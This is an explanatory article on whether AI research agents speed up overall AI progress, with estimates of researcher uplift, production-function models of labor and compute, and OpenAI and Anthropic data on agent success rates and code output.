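# AI researcher productivity and compute limits: can AI that speeds up AI research speed up AI progress?

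## How could AI tools for researchers speed up AI progress?

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents (models that can run programs and work through a task over many steps) write most of the code, start experiments, monitor training runs and look for bugs. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

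AI tools for researchers could speed up AI progress through a feedback loop. An AI model takes over part of the work of AI research, so the researchers who use it get more done in a week. They find better ways to train models sooner, and the company uses those methods to build its next model. That model is more capable, so it takes over more of the research, and the cycle repeats. The end point would be what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

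If an AI tool makes research 1.5 times as fast, a year's worth of progress takes eight months. Progress then stays at that faster pace as long as nothing else changes. For it to keep accelerating, each new model has to speed up research further, by enough to outweigh whatever makes each improvement harder than the last.

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Today's companies instead have AI that does some research tasks very well and others poorly, while people and chips supply the rest. In Epoch AI's *Toward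 an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho point out that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, begin well before AI does all of the research, because partial help may already be substantial.

### What AI researchers do all day

A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text would produce a better model. The researcher writes code to prepare the new mix, trains a few small models with it and a few without, and compares their scores. If the new mix scores better, the team tries it on larger models, where many promising ideas fail. Changes that still help are used in the next large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. These steps require both research labor, which is the thinking, coding and supervising done by people or AI systems, and compute, which is the processing power of AI chips.

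| Step | Research labor | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose an idea | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Write the code | Nearly all of it | Little, apart from short tests |
| Run experiments | Some, to set up and watch the runs | A great deal |
| Read the results | Nearly all of it | Little |
| Launch a large training run | A team prepares and monitors it | A very large amount for a single run |

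The columns overlap a little, because AI agents need chips to do their work. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

Agents have taken on some of these steps more than others. The research group Epoch AI divided the work into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate) and more than sixty tasks, then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the same categories and found that in January 2026 most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every category, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring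 training runs. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

Anthropic similarly reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose which goals to pursue.

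Uneven speedups matter because the slow steps limit how fast the whole job gets done. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can do at most twice as much of the same mix of work, since the other half takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck when Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it. Compute can also be a bottleneck. An experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week takes a week no matter who wrote the code, unless someone makes the code more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and chips as dependent on each other, because researchers need chips to learn which of their ideas are any good, and the chips are only useful if researchers come up with experiments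 worth running.

### Compute and software progress

People measure compute either in operations, meaning single arithmetic steps, or in chip-hours. Training compute is the amount used in the training run that produces a given model. R&D compute is everything a company uses to develop models, including all the experiments and the final training runs, but not the compute used to answer customers' questions. Two companies could use equal training compute for their flagship models while one has ten times as much R&D compute and can therefore test far more ideas. Outsiders seldom know how a company splits its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that the public should be able to track this split, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee the agents.

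Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods rather than more compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less training compute a company needs to reach the same capability as before.

Suppose the old recipe needs 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of capability, and a researcher finds a method that gets there with half as many. A company with the chips for 10²⁶ operations can now train the same model at half the cost. Or it can use its whole budget and get the model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations under the old recipe, which would have meant running twice as many chips for the same length of time. For that training run, the method is worth a doubling of chips. Effective compute puts both kinds of gain on one scale:

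effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software progress

In the example, effective compute is 10²⁶ × 2. Because the two terms multiply, a company that also doubles its training compute that year ends up with four times the effective compute it had. In practice, a change that halves the compute needed to train a small model may save much less on a large one. This is a reason to test the change at several sizes first, which uses up R&D compute.

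Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the training compute needed to reach a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that bought no new chips but kept up with the field's methods would have about six times as much effective compute after a year. If AI tools speed up research, their most direct effect would be to increase this rate.

### How companies train models, and how Epoch AI scores them

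In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and by doing so picks up much of its general knowledge and language skill. Companies track this stage with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't measure what the model learns afterwards.

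The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program can check the answers, such as the solution to a math problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Companies also use reinforcement learning for qualities that are harder for a program to check, such as helpfulness and honesty.

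Telling whether the resulting models improve faster than before requires a measure that works for years, but a single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because scores cluster near zero when it is too hard for them and near 100% when it is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale, a method Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and a slope for how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-curve, rising fastest when capability and difficulty are close and levelling off when the benchmark is far too hard or too easy for the model. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.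 The original analysis combined around 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a steeper rise in scores over time means faster progress. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete. In simulations, the method reliably detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months.

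The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it uses, and companies can tune models to do well on those benchmarks. A steeper line also doesn't show what caused it, since either more chips or better research would make it steeper.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about AI's effect on AI research comes from treating different quantities as one.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to report, but it is a poor guide to productivity. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code that has little value.

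Researcher uplift is how many times more useful work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a good way to understand such a claim (Mythos is an Anthropic model from 2026). If the uplift is 4, the company should be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to trade them for staff who work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered an uplift that large very unlikely.

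Another measure is the speed of software progress. It depends on experiments as well as researchers, so it rises by less than the uplift. The last measure is the overall speedup, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. It includes gains from every cause, such as new chips.

A rough calculation shows that a large increase in code output can produce a much smaller speedup in research. Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR with which some colleagues disagree, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Kwa calculated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times the code implies a researcher productivity uplift of about 2.8. (This can exceed the limit of 2 from Amdahl's law because Kwa's model lets extra code partly substitute for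 other work.) Under a formula that also gives weight to compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.77 times as fast. Kwa calls this R&D uplift, and it is in effect a speedup of software progress, since the number of chips stays the same.

The overall speedup also depends on growth in training compute. Epoch AI's sixfold yearly gain in efficiency amounts to about 2.6 doublings of effective compute. If training compute also triples each year, it adds 1.6 doublings, for a total of 4.2. If software progress then runs 1.77 times as fast, it supplies 4.6 doublings, and the total rises to 6.2. In this example, writing eight times as much code makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, though each figure in the calculation fairly describes a different quantity. The inputs are too uncertain for the result to serve as an estimate.

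Anyone who quotes a speedup therefore has to say what sped up. AP (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. This figure measures the overall pace of development and doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

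### What could cancel the gain

Scarce compute is the most immediate obstacle. If researchers produce twice as many ideas but have the same chips to test them on, many of the extra ideas have to wait. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic also says that progress may eventually need more chips and energy than the world currently has.

Ideas may also get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so the next doubling of efficiency can take more work than the last. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, a company whose research output also doubles each time will progress at a steady pace, because the feedback loop will only offset the rising difficulty.

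The remaining worry is that reinforcement learning may have diminishing returns. The best score on the capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress and each further step now takes far more training than the last, faster research could do little more than offset the diminishing returns. Longer training runs would also leave fewer chips for experiments.

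## How much does faster research work help when compute is limited?

When AI makes researchers work faster, software progress also speeds up, but by a smaller factor. How much smaller depends on how well researchers can work around a shortage of chips. Economists and AI forecasters estimate the difference with a few simple formulas that compare a company with a baseline, such as the same company without AI tools. Labor, compute and research speed all equal 1 at the baseline, so a labor value of 10 means that the whole staff works ten times as fast.

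### When the experiments take as long as before

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and the researchers spend five of them waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes their own work ten times as fast, the five weeks of work shrink to half a week and the project takes five and a half weeks, which is 1.8 times as fast as before. If their work took no time, the project would still take five weeks, which is only twice as fast as before.

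This is Amdahl's law again, and in general form it is:

speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Here w is the share of the time spent waiting, and s is how many times faster the rest of the work gets. As s grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/w. A project that spends a fifth of its time waiting can become at most five times as fast. If the rest of its work gets ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times as fast.

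Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to academic science, where legal agreements between universities, access to protected genomic data, hiring and peer review can each take months. AI researchers wait mainly for chips. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine having much faster AI workers, and most named experiment runtime as the main constraint.

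Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but researchers with more time would probably change it. They could think for longer before choosing an experiment, try the idea on a smaller model, stop a failing run on its first day, or rewrite the training code so that it wastes less chip time. Each of these shortens the wait, so the limit of 2 is too low if researchers can do them. But the wait would grow if every team sent ten times as many experiments to the same chips.

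### Trading labor against compute

A production function allows for this kind of adjustment, because it lets extra labor partly make up for missing compute. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this version for AI research:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents measure how strongly research speed responds to each input. For example, 1% more labor makes research about 0.55% faster. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Doubling labor alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast.

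At fixed compute, the second term equals 1, so the uplift of 2.83 that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code output gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times the speed. An uplift of 10 gives about 3.5 times the speed. Speed has no ceiling, but each doubling requires 3.52 times as much labor, so going four times as fast takes an uplift of about 12, and going eight times as fast takes about 44.

If compute triples while labor stays fixed, research becomes about 1.6 times as fast. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. Getting the same gain from labor would require an uplift of about 2.5. If a company's uplift reached 3.52 over two years while its compute grew eightfold, it would do research 5.1 times as fast, and more of that gain would come from compute than from labor.

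Greenblatt's exponents are a personal estimate, and he finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. The choice matters a good deal:

| Change from the baseline | Labor exponent 0.7 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift of 2.83, same compute | 2.1 times the speed | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Uplift of 10, same compute | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Three times the compute, same labor | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

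He expects the formula to be roughly right for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and is less sure about anything larger.

Researchers can also estimate the exponents from a company's budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its money well, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. Suppose a company spends $55 million on labor and $45 million on compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, another 1% of labor costs $550,000 and adds 0.55% to research speed, while another 1% of compute costs $450,000 and adds 0.45%. A dollar buys the same gain either way, so the company has no reason to move money from one to the other, as it would if the exponents were different. However, the budget only reflects what the company believes about its inputs, and outsiders rarely see it. Cunningham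 and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models as researchers.

That last item complicates the idea of fixed compute, since agents need chips too. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that moves a fifth of its experiment chips to agents loses about 10% of its research speed, and the agents have to provide an uplift of 1.2 to make up for it.

The most skeptical assumption is that the labor exponent is zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on compute for experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find, but not on labor. Even a hundredfold increase in researcher productivity would not speed up algorithmic progress in this model. The paper defends leaving out labor as plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, and doing so also keeps the model simple.

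Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. An uplift of 4 makes research 2.15 times as fast, but faster research only speeds up the algorithmic part, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). By the same arithmetic, a company needs an uplift of about 5.3 to double the speed of overall progress.

### When extra labor runs into a ceiling

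The Cobb-Douglas function has an odd implication. With enough labor, a company could do research as fast as it liked on a single chip. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general, and it can include a hard limit:

research speed = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how important compute is at the baseline. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is related to ρ by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

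As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is positive, labor and compute are substitutes, and a company could in principle do research with no compute. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

To find the ceiling, keep compute at 1. The formula becomes:

research speed = [α + (1 − α) × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ)

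When ρ is negative, labor^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows (at ρ = −1, it is 1/labor), so the speed approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out this ceiling for equal weights (α = 0.5). If ρ = −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the baseline speed. If ρ = −1, it is 0.5^(−1), or twice the baseline speed. The second case matches the ten-week project because the CES formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/labor), which is Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting.

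| Increase in labor, same compute | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.4 times the speed | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 2 |

(The Cobb-Douglas column uses equal exponents of 0.5, so a tenfold increase gives 3.2 here rather than 3.5.)

When labor doubles, as in the first row, the three cases give almost the same result. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, so it is hard to settle which case is right with current data. The results differ widely only at uplifts that no company has reached, and the argument about runaway progress is about uplifts of that size.

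The ceiling on research speed depends heavily on the compute weight α, as well as on ρ, which measures how well labor replaces compute. With ρ = −0.2, a compute weight of 0.7 puts the ceiling at about 6, and a weight of 0.3 puts it at about 410. People who agree on ρ could therefore differ almost seventyfold about how fast research could go. Forethought treats α as less important than ρ and sets it to one half throughout.

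The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute. If a company with a ceiling of 32 triples its chips, its ceiling rises to 96. Conversely, a company that keeps adding chips without adding labor eventually runs short of people or agents to use them.

### When AI can do only some of the tasks

A similar ceiling can limit the uplift even before accounting for limits on compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that people must do. The tasks are complements, so more finished code is of limited use if nobody has decided what to test. In this model, "compute" means the chips that run AI workers. The paper leaves the compute needed for experiments to other work.

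Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and AI labor becomes unlimited. People can then spend all their time on the other half. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, research output doubles, as Amdahl's law predicts. Tadepalli's main calculation uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, which allows some substitution, and output can then grow to at most about 5.9 times its original level. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10 times without substitution and about 370 times with Tadepalli's elasticity.

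Cheaper AI labor therefore brings a company closer to its ceiling, while teaching AI to do new tasks raises that ceiling.

### More workers or faster workers

The labor input in Greenblatt's formula is serial labor acceleration, which he defines as everyone at the company working some number of times faster. He distinguishes this from parallel labor acceleration, where the company adds enough staff with similar skills and knowledge to grow by that factor.

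Ten people usually get less done than one equally skilled person working ten times as fast. The fast worker could do all ten people's tasks one after another in the same time, but ten people can't always divide up the fast worker's tasks, because some steps depend on earlier ones. The fast worker can read the result of the first experiment before choosing the second. Ten people who start at once have to choose their first experiments without knowing each other's results, so some of them will try the same idea. They will also all spend time explaining their work to each other, which the fast worker doesn't need to do.

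Forecasters usually represent this loss with another exponent, often written λ (lambda). A team n times as large gets as much done as the original team would working n^λ times as fast. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000, since larger teams should have more trouble dividing up the work. With an exponent of 0.5, halfway between the two, ten times as many workers get as much done as the original workers would at 3.2 times the speed. At fixed compute, Greenblatt's formula then gives 1.9 times the research speed, compared with 3.5 times for workers who are ten times as fast.

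Even this may be too generous, because a constant exponent implies that a company can go as fast as it likes by adding enough workers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, since they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell argues that the tools for dividing and combining work limit how many researchers are useful at any one time.

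New copies of an AI worker can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without any training period. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may overlook the same idea.

OpenAI's count of agent workdays is therefore more like a headcount than a speed, so using it as an uplift in the formula would be a mistake.

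### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that a very large increase in labor would help a great deal, even with no extra compute. They imagine three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff, who get a fiftieth of the working time, and none is better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, and they all work 50 times as fast and match the best people in the field.

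Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a similar gain. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little faster, has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

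The CES function provides one possible explanation, because under it losing labor can slow research far more than gaining labor speeds it up. If we ignore staff quality and use the exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 for team size, SlowCorp has about 1/150 of NormalCorp's labor and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much. Under Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas formula, SlowCorp is then 16 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is 16 times faster. Under a CES function with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, SlowCorp is 23 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only 7 times faster. With ρ = −1, SlowCorp is almost 80 times slower and AutomatedCorp is just twice as fast.

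Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and compare it to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would lose most of the crop, while one with a hundred times the water would gain little. They doubt that this asymmetry matters much in AI, because the compute used in research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and it would be a coincidence if labor and compute were perfectly balanced now. If compute has grown much faster than labor, labor should be the scarcer input, and adding more of it should help a lot.

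This is a good reply as long as an experiment needs about as much compute as it used to. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, compute could still be the bottleneck. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell significantly in the ten years to 2025, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. But Forethought doubts that this was a bottleneck, because algorithmic progress would have slowed down if it had been.

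### What researchers would need to measure

The formulas turn the question of whether AI speeds up its own development into four quantities that someone could try to measure.

- Researcher uplift, preferably as a serial speedup. A count of agents or lines of code needs converting first.
- How easily labor can replace compute, which means both ρ and the weight on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. A randomized experiment with different amounts of each would be better, but it would be expensive.
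- The growth of compute, divided between experiments, training runs and the agents themselves. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they allocate it.
- How quickly new ideas get harder to find, since the formulas only give research speed at a single moment.

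## How much more do AI researchers get done with AI?

Most estimates of researcher uplift for the first half of 2026 fall between about 1.5x and 4x, which is too wide a range to settle the argument. These estimates come from usage logs, counts of code and surveys, all of which can overstate how useful AI is. The best-known controlled experiment, which is older, found that AI made people slower.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

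In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could do with AI and comparing how long the tasks took. Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average. At that rate, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 120 with it, but the developer believed it had taken about 80. The developers had therefore overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

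The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which needed far more supervision than today's agents, and Kwa thinks inexperience with AI tools explains part of the result. The developers' mistaken impressions are still relevant, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's impressions.

METR has since been unable to run a new randomized trial, because developers had come to strongly prefer working with AI and such a trial requires them to do a random share of their work without it. If those who gain the most refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks where AI helps them most, the trial will underestimate the uplift. When METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, they reported an uplift of around 2.

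### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The median OpenAI researcher went from using about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. But these totals count the time an agent spends on a mistaken idea the same as the time it spends finding a serious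 bug.

Task success is more informative. In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the research tasks that people gave them, with nobody stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. If they stop giving agents the tasks that usually fail, the success rate rises even when the agents are no better. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better agents.

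Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

A made-up example shows how much the success rate matters. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Explaining it to an agent takes 20 minutes, and checking the result takes another 20. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand.

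| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Uplift on this task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 179 minutes | 1.0 |
| 46% | 137 minutes | 1.3 |
| 79% | 78 minutes | 2.3 |

With these numbers, delegating wastes time unless the agent's success rate is at least 22%. At March's rate the researcher would have gained almost nothing, while at October's rate they save about a quarter of their time. Small improvements in reliability can therefore turn a tool that isn't worth using into one that people use all day, which may be part of why spending rose so suddenly.

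Real researchers do better than this, because a failed attempt often leaves some useful code, and a short correction can rescue an agent that has gone wrong. OpenAI's September figures on human interventions showed that such rescues are common. Those figures rely on an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and they leave out cases with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. But the company's compute also grew a lot over that period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

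### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that the amount of code its staff merged into the company's shared codebase each day, per person, was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

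Kwa's uplift estimate of about 2.8, from July 2026, starts from this eightfold rise. It combines code with a researcher's other work, such as thinking, running experiments and writing up results, in a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work doesn't change, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

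An obvious objection is that code may be a poor substitute for other work. Eight times as much code might be nearly useless to a researcher who has no more time to think about what to do with it. Kwa tests this with a CES function, where σ now measures how well code can replace a researcher's other work. The answer hardly changes:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed that would explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
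| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

This works because Kwa starts from how much code people produce, which depends on both how fast they code and how much of their time they choose to spend on it. When σ = 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers have little reason to spend time on extra code. They would produce eight times as much only if AI made coding extremely fast. Coding would then fill 17% of the week instead of half, and most of the gain would come from the time this frees, which is enough for about 1.7 times as much of everything else.

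At σ = 2, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers would spend 83% of their time on it. A much smaller speedup in coding, of 4.8 times, is then enough to explain the eightfold rise. Researchers would do only about a third as much other work as before, but the extra code would make up for that. Both cases give an uplift close to 2.8.

The close agreement is partly luck. Small changes in σ around 1 have almost no effect on the estimate when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

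The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa says half is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked, but is quite uncertain about it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. A company could narrow this range by looking at how its staff spent their time before 2025.

### When more code isn't more research

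The calculation so far assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI. It may be worth less, since AI speeds up some code more than other code. A researcher can let an agent write a plotting script with little supervision, but has to read every line of a change to a large training run. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

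AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. That estimate is very rough because it comes from ten developers using old models. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, near the middle of the range, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times rather than 8. Adjusting for high-stakes code as well gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1.

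Kwa argues that verbosity is unlikely to explain much more than this. AI already wrote most of the code at Anthropic when output was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models don't seem to write much wordier code. So the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times must be mostly additional code that does something.

The code could still do something unimportant. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have built a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redone a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. They wouldn't have done either by hand. The economist Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks", because people choose the luxury version once it takes little effort.

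A CES function allows for some of this, since each extra line of code is worth less than the one before when σ is low. But it also assumes that researchers stop writing code when their time would be better spent elsewhere. They may keep going, because working with agents is fun and producing a lot of code feels like progress.

If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it should be, and half of what remains has almost no value, the amount of useful code has risen to only about 2.7 times what it was, and the basic estimate of uplift falls from 2.8 to 1.6. Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely and settles on about 2.5. One reason not to go lower is that the calculation leaves out AI's help with anything other than code. If AI also makes the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

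A figure around 2 seems easier to defend than 2.8, though I'm not certain. Verbosity and low-value code both inflate the estimate, and nobody outside Anthropic can measure either.

### How much of Anthropic's research AI leads

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development that AI leads, a measure that doesn't rely on counting lines of code. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

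According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying specificity. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so Anthropic is relying on its own model to judge how much that model contributes.

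The index weights tasks by human working time, so if the 26% of work that Claude leads took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, staff would get about 1.35 times as much done. Any larger uplift would have to come from work that people and Claude do together. More than 90% of all work is at the level of collaboration or above, so this shared work is most of the total, but the index doesn't measure how much time collaboration saves.

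Productivity also probably changed less than the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. A task counts as AI-led once the person supervises Claude instead of working alongside it, and that change could save a lot of time or very little.

### What staff say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible. By the autumn, staff estimates had risen to about 12 times.

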